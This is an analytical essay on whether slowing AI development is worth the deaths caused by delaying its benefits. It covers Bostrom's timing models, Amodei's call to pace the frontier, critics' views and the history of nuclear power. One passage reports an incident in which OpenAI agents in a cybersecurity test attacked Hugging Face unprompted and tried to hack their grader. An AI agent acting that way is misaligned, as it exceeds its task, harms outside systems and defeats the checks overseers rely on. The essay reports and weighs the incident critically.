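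Adding a discount rate changes the results a great deal when safety progress is slow. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. When progress is fast, the discount rate hardly matters. At 50% a year, the wait is 3.9 years with or without it.

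If life after a successful launch is also better, people lose more by waiting for it. Suppose it is twice as good, the discount rate is 3%, the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the risk a year. The optimal wait then falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements in life after launch have a limited effect, because a better future also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it. If life became ten times as good, the optimal wait would still be 4.1 years.

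A large gap in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting. In the same example without a gap, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life will be twice as good afterward, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

Bostrom then accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He uses a standard economic formula in which each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. The value of x years is proportional to x^(1 − γ), and a larger γ means more caution. He sets γ to 0.26, a middle value from studies in health economics. With this adjustment, the wait in the example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

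That amount of caution is quite mild. Under the formula, a person with a γ of 0.26 would turn down the coin flip but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of a doubled lifespan. Even at 0.35, the highest value Bostrom tests, the person would accept a 36% chance of death. Many people would surely refuse both gambles. The studies estimated how people value ordinary lengths of life, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would weigh the risk of dying now against the chance to live for centuries.

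### Moving fast, then pausing

In the models so far, someone could launch today and safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with two phases. The first lasts until developers can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence. The second is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

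He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause. Before the pause, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it begins, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress slows again after they have solved the easier problems. In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months and then 25% a year for one year, which nearly halves the risk in the first 16 months. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

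The table shows the best length of pause in four of his eight scenarios, in which safety work before AGI removes 5% of the risk each year. They include the 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and the middle level of caution. The starting risk is the probability of catastrophe from an immediate launch, before any of this work.

| AGI becomes possible | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
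|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep coming up because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points. The model shows that it makes sense to pause while safety research is going unusually well and to end the pause when it slows. Bostrom offers this schedule as plausible, but the model provides no evidence that research will follow it, or that the good period will last 16 months rather than five years.

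If the decision-maker can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often the best choice in the model. For example, if AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would still bring the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

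In the model, hurrying means launching at a risk of about 26%, while waiting ten years and then taking the same pause means launching at about 16%. People who hurry accept the extra ten percentage points of risk to get the benefits a decade sooner.

Researchers also don't need to fix the length of the pause in advance if they can test the system as they go. Bostrom adds a series of imperfect tests that a dangerous system usually fails. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios they shorten the pause, because a system that keeps passing can be launched sooner. He says the benefit depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

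The advice is also hard to apply without knowing when a slowdown should begin. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, because companies may deploy a series of increasingly capable systems. People who agree with his model could still disagree about whether a slowdown now would come too early or at the right time.

### The death rate in the model

The timing results depend heavily on m0, the share of people who die during a year of waiting. Bostrom's value of 2.5% is too high, at more than three times the actual rate. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of 8.2 billion people.

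The error is in calculating the yearly death rate from the average number of years people have left. That average is roughly 40 years, and if the risk of death were the same at every age, 1 in 40 people would die each year. But the risk is very low for the young and climbs steeply in old age, and the world's population is fairly young, so most people now alive will die decades from now. In the model, 22% of the people now alive, or about 1.8 billion, would die in the next ten years. Barnett's estimate for a decade was 680 million.

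This correction doesn't affect the rule for choosing between now and never, which depends only on how long people can expect to live, but it does change the result of the timing rule. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, rather than the two required with Bostrom's input. A year's delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point is therefore worthwhile with the actual death rate but not with Bostrom's input.

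Using 0.76% in his basic formula lengthens the best delay. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 50% a year, it rises from 2.6 years to 4.4. With progress of 10% a year, it rises from eight months to about 11 years. The second result is somewhat too long because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the delays under discussion are a few years long, where an error of this size matters most.

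The correction also weakens the case for hurrying to AGI. In the ten-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, hurrying gives a person about a 74% chance of surviving the launch. Waiting out the decade raises that to 84%, but only for people who live to see the launch. If people die at 2.5% a year, the overall chance of survival with waiting falls to 66%, which is worse than hurrying. Using Barnett's estimate that 8.3% die over the decade, that chance is 77%, which is better than hurrying. Adding Bostrom's discount rate, doubled quality of life and risk aversion makes the two options almost equal.

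Bostrom's appendices don't address the problem. The first derives m0 from the 40 years of remaining life, and the later ones keep that value until AGI becomes possible. He does test a death rate that doubles to 5% or drops to 0.07% at that point. The actual rate lies between his usual 2.5% and the lower figure, so those results give a rough range. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at the higher rate and 6.3 years at the lower one. If the starting risk is 20%, the range is only nine months to 1.3 years. He says the lower death rate has a limited effect partly because the 3% discount rate outweighs it. The error therefore matters most in the basic model, where mortality is the only reason to hurry.

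### Who should want to hurry

Many people's risk of dying is far from the average. Someone of 85 may not live through even a short pause, while a healthy teenager can wait 20 years with little risk of dying. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, young and old people should accept very different levels of risk. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, a child with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 22%, and an old person with eight years left should accept up to 71%. Concern for relatives narrows the gap, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

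Some moral views give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that such views usually favor an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers one exception, the idea that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. This would favor the young and a longer delay. He rejects it, arguing that people find extra years of old age unappealing because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove.

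He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would gamble with it. People who won't trade two months for excellent health might well refuse an operation that could kill them right away.

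### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom limits his conclusions more than the surgery analogy suggests. He leaves out the impersonal view, which also counts the good lives of people who may never exist and so gives far more weight to the risk of extinction. He had planned to analyze timing from that view too, but left it for later work that he says may never get done. A note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

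He told critics there that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one theory in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that gives some weight to each of several moral theories.

The models also assume that somebody can choose the date. In practice nobody controls it, and Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". One reader predicted that people would still quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

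## The case for slowing AI despite the cost

Many people who want to slow AI agree with Barnett that patients may die during the delay. One lost his father to a disease that became curable soon afterward, and another carries a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer. They disagree about how long the delay should last, but they all think the danger of continuing at the current pace is worse than the loss of those patients.

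### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei was studying physics at Princeton when his father, who had a rare illness, died in 2006. He then switched to biology. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that within four years a breakthrough turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei later moved into AI because he thought biology was too complex for human researchers to work out alone. In 2025 he said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. He said he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

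In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (August 2025), interviewer John Collison asked whether the bigger danger was that regulation would slow AI and people would miss out on its benefits. Amodei replied that he understood the stakes because he had relatives who died of diseases that doctors could cure a few years later. But he said some of AI's dangers threatened civilization. Though he opposed a pause, he suggested accepting 9% annual economic growth instead of 10% to insure against those dangers.

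In January 2026, Amodei still opposed slowing AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping it or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and could use some of that lead to build more carefully.

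Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, while acknowledging what patients might lose. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentioned his father and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, a delay of a year or two would decide whether many people who are already ill live or die.

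Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second was an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked for the attack, and it had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet with a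 botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The incident is good evidence that current agents sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers never wanted. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of human extinction. The botnet is Amodei's extrapolation, and even that would be an economic disaster that people could recover from.

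He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever other companies did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
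3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Under this plan companies would keep training new models, but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Slowing down to study them, he writes, would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause near the end, except that Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come.

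His case depends most on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Under the rule derived from Bostrom's model, using the actual death rate, a two-year delay at a starting risk of 20% is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about 1.2 percentage points, so a large reduction would easily be enough.

Amodei's two reasons explain why he finds AI more dangerous than he did in January, but they don't remove the obstacles he described then, since authoritarian countries still have every incentive to carry on. He accepts that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but insisted that developers must slow down during this period. He has moved from favoring a slight moderation to favoring a slowdown that governments would enforce, which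 is well short of a pause.

"We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlines a law that would, among other things, make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain. About 26 million people die of all causes in five months, so that is roughly the most deaths a five-month delay could cause, if AI would otherwise have prevented every one of them.

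### A patient who wants to wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has known Amodei for 15 years. They met at Stanford when she was 20 and had just learned that she carried a mutation that causes breast, ovarian and other cancers. He was working on early detection of cancer and became her mentor. In June 2026 she explained in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* why she was hoping for delays, and even hoping that OpenAI's GPT-6 would disappoint.

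Pierson has much to gain from a cure. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed the disease at 45. In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%.

Part of Pierson's answer is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI is strongest where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and coding. Cancer data come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which take time, and researchers can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers have barely used the tools they already have, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Her students now describe an analysis in plain English and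 let AI write the code.

The other part concerns everything else that powerful AI would do. If a cure for cancer were the only result, Pierson writes, she would cheer for it. She illustrates her worry with the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that someone might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. For Pierson, this shows that institutions aren't ready for releases at this speed. It also shows that haste can delay medical progress, since patients can't benefit from a model that is too dangerous to release.

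Pierson's title suggests a bigger sacrifice than her reasoning involves. She expects to lose little from a slowdown, because she thinks the cure is a long way off anyway. Someone with her mutation who believed Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years would be giving up much more, and Pierson doesn't claim that such a person should agree with her. She also can't speak for patients who are already dying, who have the most to gain from faster AI development by Bostrom's reasoning.

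Tristan Harris also questions whether AI can cure cancer, which killed his mother in 2018 and kills almost 10 million people a year. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, he describes the argument about an "invisible graveyard", the people who would have lived if AI had come sooner. He accepts that anyone who slows AI down is in effect letting people die, but only if AI really can cure cancer.

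### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledge that AI could help the sick. In a press profile quoted by the blogger Currier, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky whether shutting down AI development would delay cures. "We totally acknowledge the good effects," he replied. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, he and Soares write that enough scientific progress could solve cancer, heart disease and the diseases of aging. They say they dream of such futures themselves.

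They want a ban because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill the patients along with everyone else. Soares told Mounk, the host of a political podcast, that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying". He says developers grow such systems by adjusting a network's billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and don't design the goals it ends up with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argued that nobody gets a second try with superintelligence, and called for an international ban on research toward it. He wants the United States, China and other countries to impose it together.

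If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a ban involves hardly any trade-off. A cancer patient who dies during the ban would otherwise have died when the superintelligence was launched, probably without a cure arriving first. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see the choice as one between rushing ahead and taking the time to do the job properly, not between gambling now and never having the benefits. But the trade-off is this small only if catastrophe is very likely. If the probability is 10% or 20%, most of the patients who die waiting would have survived the launch, and a ban is justified only if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh those deaths.

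Eli Lifland takes a position between theirs and Amodei's. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he would resume work, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.

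Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has long wanted more caution, objects that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example. If Amodei is too optimistic, his slowdown is too short, and the people who die during it would have died for a fairly small gain in safety.

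### Why they think waiting is better

These writers all compare two losses. Suppose a cure for heart disease arrives in 2034 instead of 2032. Many people who would have lived die in those two years, but everyone who falls ill later still gets the cure. If AI kills everyone in 2032, nobody gets it, including the patients that developers were hurrying to save. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay with the 95% forecast, Amodei had already written that AI and many of its benefits seemed inevitable "unless the risks derail everything", but he thought people could do much more to change the risks.

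A delayed cure still arrives, but too late for some people, as it did for Amodei's father. Their deaths are as final as deaths in a catastrophe, so whether to slow AI has to depend on how many people are at risk as well as on irreversibility.

In the case Harris describes, if AI would cure cancer completely, a one-year delay would kill about 10 million people, or 0.12% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more people on average than it killed if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. With ordinary lifespans, counting life-years instead of lives would lower that threshold, because cancer patients are mostly older than average. If AI would prevent every death, as Barnett supposes, the threshold rises to about 0.76 points. Neither threshold is high for someone who thinks AI has a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone and that researchers know how to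 use the time. For someone who thinks the whole risk is 0.1%, no delay could reduce it enough to meet even the lower threshold.

This comparison also assumes that the restriction ends. That could take decades. In Jeffries's history of nuclear power, the United States went 36 years without breaking ground on a new reactor. A 90-day waiting period has an end date, though Amodei would let an agency extend it. A ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe might not end in the lifetime of anyone who is now ill.

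Critics disagree most sharply with Barnett and Jeffries's view that technologies become safe through use. Soares replies that this works only if somebody survives to fix what went wrong. The attack on Hugging Face fits either view. Barnett could call it a normal step in making agents safer, because it did little damage and developers learned from it. Amodei fears that the next failure of the same kind will be far larger. The two sides disagree about whether AI's failures will get worse slowly enough for people to correct each one before the next.

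Most of the people who would share the risk have had no say in it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats their lack of consent as a separate objection.

### The dispute over motives

Sam Altman backed Amodei's call. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which he promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was also in favor, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia was not, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Huang had said in 2025 that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", which Amodei called an outrageous lie. Huang has interests of his own, because Nvidia sells the chips that developers need and Amodei had been campaigning to restrict their export to China.

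Others found the companies' sudden agreement suspicious. Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing the manifestos of technology executives, makes a more careful objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he is saying, and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead that November. He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, since the government would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

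Karpf objects most to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf says those supervisors have an effect only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also sees a problem with the evaluators' pay, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, while matching those salaries would take money from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He expects the arrangement to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

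Amodei's November proposals address some of this. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every leading company and to let the government block the release or internal use of dangerous models. He also says a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Karpf's question about pay would still need an answer.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the stronger accusation that companies talk about extinction to hype their products, distract people from present harms or win rules that shut out competitors. Scott Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false". He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or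 more. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though this could have cost him $2 million.

Alexander also shows that the heads of the companies were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking about getting AI organizations to cooperate on safety. Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be an "incredibly dumb" way to make money.

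This is strong evidence against Trent and against Andreessen's suggestion that executives are exaggerating to get rules that protect them. It doesn't count against Karpf, who never doubted that Amodei was sincere. A person can honestly fear a technology for 13 years and still favor the remedies that suit his company. Karpf and Andreessen both distrust executives who ask for regulation, but Andreessen wants fewer rules and Karpf wants regulators to write tougher ones without the industry's help.

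The companies are better judged by what they give up than by what they say. Along with his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period and delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the later training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

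## Did fear of nuclear power kill people?

Nuclear power is the best documented of the historical cases, and Andreessen and Jeffries both rely on it heavily. They argue that reactors kill fewer people than the fossil-fuel plants they replace, that fear stopped countries from building reactors or made them shut existing ones, and that very many people died as a result. The evidence that reactors are safer is strong. Fear's role varied by country, and the published death tolls differ too much to all be right.

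### Deaths per unit of electricity

Jeffries took his figure of 1.8 million lives saved from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, a paper by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013). They calculated that reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, compared with a world in which every country made the same electricity from coal and gas. They assumed that coal plants would have replaced reactors that averaged more than 65% of their maximum output, and gas plants would have replaced the rest. This gave a mix of about 95% coal and 5% gas.

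They then multiplied the electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour, which is roughly what a large reactor produces in six or seven weeks, and subtracted the deaths from nuclear power itself. For the world as a whole, the calculation is approximately

deaths prevented = terawatt-hours × (0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.07)

or about 27 deaths for every terawatt-hour. The rates cover accidents and air pollution at every stage, from mining to waste disposal. Undark quotes similar rates from the statistics site Our World in Data, which also cover wind and solar power.

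| Deaths per terawatt-hour | Kharecha and Hansen (range) | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 (7.2 to 114) | 24.6 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 (0.7 to 11.2) | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Wind | | 0.04 |
| Solar | | 0.02 |

The coal and gas rates in both columns come from the same 2007 review in *The Lancet*, so their agreement is little extra evidence that they are right. Nobody knows precisely how many people coal smoke kills. In *Fossil Fuels Do Far More Harm Than Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen put the uncertainty at about a factor of four in either direction, so the true total could be anywhere from 460,000 to more than seven million.

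The choice of replacement fuel matters even more. If gas plants had replaced every reactor, the same calculation gives only about 180,000 deaths. Kharecha and Hansen reply that most reactors date from before 1990, when gas plants that could run around the clock were not yet available, and that coal was cheap and plentiful. This is convincing for those decades but less so for recent ones, when a country could also have built wind and solar farms, which are about as safe as reactors.

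Other researchers, led by Benjamin Sovacool, published a critical comment on the study. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied singling out the worst estimates for coal and pointed out that they had given averages with their ranges.

They also calculated that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths in the same period. They suspect this is far too high, because by 2006 a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* projects tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years, nearly all of them undetectable among the cancers that would have happened anyway. But even 50,000 deaths would be a small fraction of 460,000. Reactors have been much safer than the coal plants that were the main alternative.

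That calculation concerns reactors that countries did build. It doesn't show how many more they would have built if people had been less afraid.

### Construction after Chernobyl

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted the operating reactors in each of the 34 countries that have ever had one. In 1985 there were 363, of which 294 were in democracies. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy in the sample added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and eventually none. The slowdown was much smaller in other countries.

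There is also some evidence that opinion changed. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after the accident, while the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%.

The date of the break is weaker evidence that Chernobyl caused it than it looks, because reactors open many years after someone decides to build them. American regulators take six or seven years just to approve a plant. A reactor that would have opened in 1990 had to be well under way by 1986, and according to Jeffries, the United States broke ground on no new reactor after 1977. Most of the American reactors missing from the early 1990s would therefore have been missing even without Chernobyl.

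The number of American reactors kept rising after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but because of the same delay, utilities were then finishing reactors they had started years before. The number would have kept rising for a while even if the accident had ended new projects. The rise therefore does not show that the accident had very little effect on construction, as the economist Alex Tabarrok concludes from these data in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024).

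Chernobyl could still have slowed or stopped work on partly built plants. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the research, attributes most of the decline to construction delays in democracies. Companies have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors worldwide since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States.

### How the fossil-fuel industry used the fear

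Makarin and his colleagues focused mainly on who made use of the fear. Coal, oil and gas companies compete with nuclear power, and the coal industry was already lobbying against it in the 1960s. The researchers matched companies' campaign donations with congressional votes on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, politicians who received more fossil-fuel money were less likely to vote for nuclear power. The change was largest on close votes and on the 37 bills that most directly affected reactor construction.

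Fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle and stayed high for a decade. Those increases are statistically borderline. There was a clearer increase after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, when donations more than doubled.

The companies didn't buy more newspaper advertising after Chernobyl, but papers that already depended more on the companies' advertising printed more articles against nuclear power.

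The British evidence is more direct, because mining unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, each of these members gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other members did. The average across all members was one such speech every four years. The mining-sponsored members did not speak more about hospitals or clean air than before, so a general concern for public health doesn't explain the change. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. Most of the extra speeches came from 1987 onwards, some time after news of the accident had faded.

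This fits Andreessen's account of Baptists and bootleggers, though here the bootleggers were coal and oil companies. The two groups sometimes overlapped. According to a book the researchers cite, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 in 1970 to Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power.

The study also complicates the claim that panic killed people. The public had reason to fear a disaster like Chernobyl, which took more than 500,000 workers and some $68 billion to clean up. People overreacted by assuming Western plants carried the same risk, since only the Soviet Union and its allies used that type of reactor. Companies and unions with money or jobs at stake then lobbied to keep public attention on the issue. The study doesn't estimate how many reactors their lobbying prevented, so nobody can use it to divide the blame between them and the frightened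 public.

### High costs and slow demand

The main rival explanation for the decline in the United States is that reactors stopped making economic sense. American utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island. They had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep growing fast. Scientific American recounts that in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. In 2016, 500 would have covered average consumption. Growth had slowed sharply because electricity stopped getting cheaper.

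Andreessen endorses President Nixon's goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. That many large plants could have produced about twice the electricity Americans used that year, so most of them would have gone unbuilt even if no government had frightened people about nuclear power.

Reactors also cost far more than their promoters had promised, at $6 billion to $12 billion each in North America and Europe. Two units in Georgia, originally estimated at $14 billion, had reached $23 billion by the time Makarin and his colleagues wrote. By contrast, they report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each.

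The Chinese figures suggest that some of the cost isn't inherent in the technology, so fear may be part of the economic explanation. Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was under construction, and opponents could keep protesting after a plant was approved. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compared American states and found that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more environmentalist, but coal plants did not. It concludes that this is suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs. Stricter rules may also have prevented accidents, in which case part of the extra cost paid for safety.

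Cost and fear are not entirely separate explanations, since fear may have raised the costs that led utilities to abandon reactors. But slower growth in electricity demand had nothing to do with fear and would have reduced construction anyway. Economists have done little to separate these causes. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) reviewed the research and found only a handful of statistical studies on how accidents affected nuclear policy and construction.

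### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and his colleagues also produced the largest estimate of the harm. They put the loss at 318 million life-years, each of which is one year of life for one person. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Pollution.** Using satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020, they compared the air over the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after the plant started up. With China left out, haze fell by about a fifth.
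2. **Health.** They converted the haze into fine particles, and the particles into life expectancy, with an index from the University of Chicago. After taking account of how many people live nearby, they got 816,058 life-years saved per plant.
3. **Missing reactors.** They estimated that Chernobyl reduced growth by 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, this comes to 389 reactors.

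Multiplying 816,058 by 389 gives roughly the published total, which includes 141 million life-years for the United States and 33 million for Britain.

They warn that the figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a reactor in the 1980s might have displaced more or less coal than one does today. They also couldn't put a value on the accidents avoided by having fewer reactors.

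The estimate is doubtful for other reasons too. The pollution effect is for a whole plant, which often has two or more reactors, but the researchers multiply it by the number of missing reactors. If the average plant has two, the total is twice as high as it should be. They also assume that a reactor due to open in 2023 would already have saved as many life-years as one due to open in 1987, although a gain in life expectancy builds up over a lifetime of cleaner air. Their count of 389 missing reactors is higher than the number of reactors in the entire world in 1985. Given the statistical margin on the 0.301 alone, the count could be anywhere from about 70 to 710.

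Kharecha and Hansen's work allows a rough check. They estimate that the world's reactors prevented 76,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2009, or about 170 per reactor. If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. At 170 deaths prevented per reactor-year, they would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths.

By contrast, if each victim of air pollution loses ten years of life, 318 million life-years is about 32 million deaths, 25 times as many. Even Kharecha and Hansen's large margin of error is far too small to account for the difference. Tabarrok also thinks the Chicago index gives high results, but he considers the main conclusion "almost certainly correct": Chernobyl killed many more people by holding back nuclear power than it did directly.

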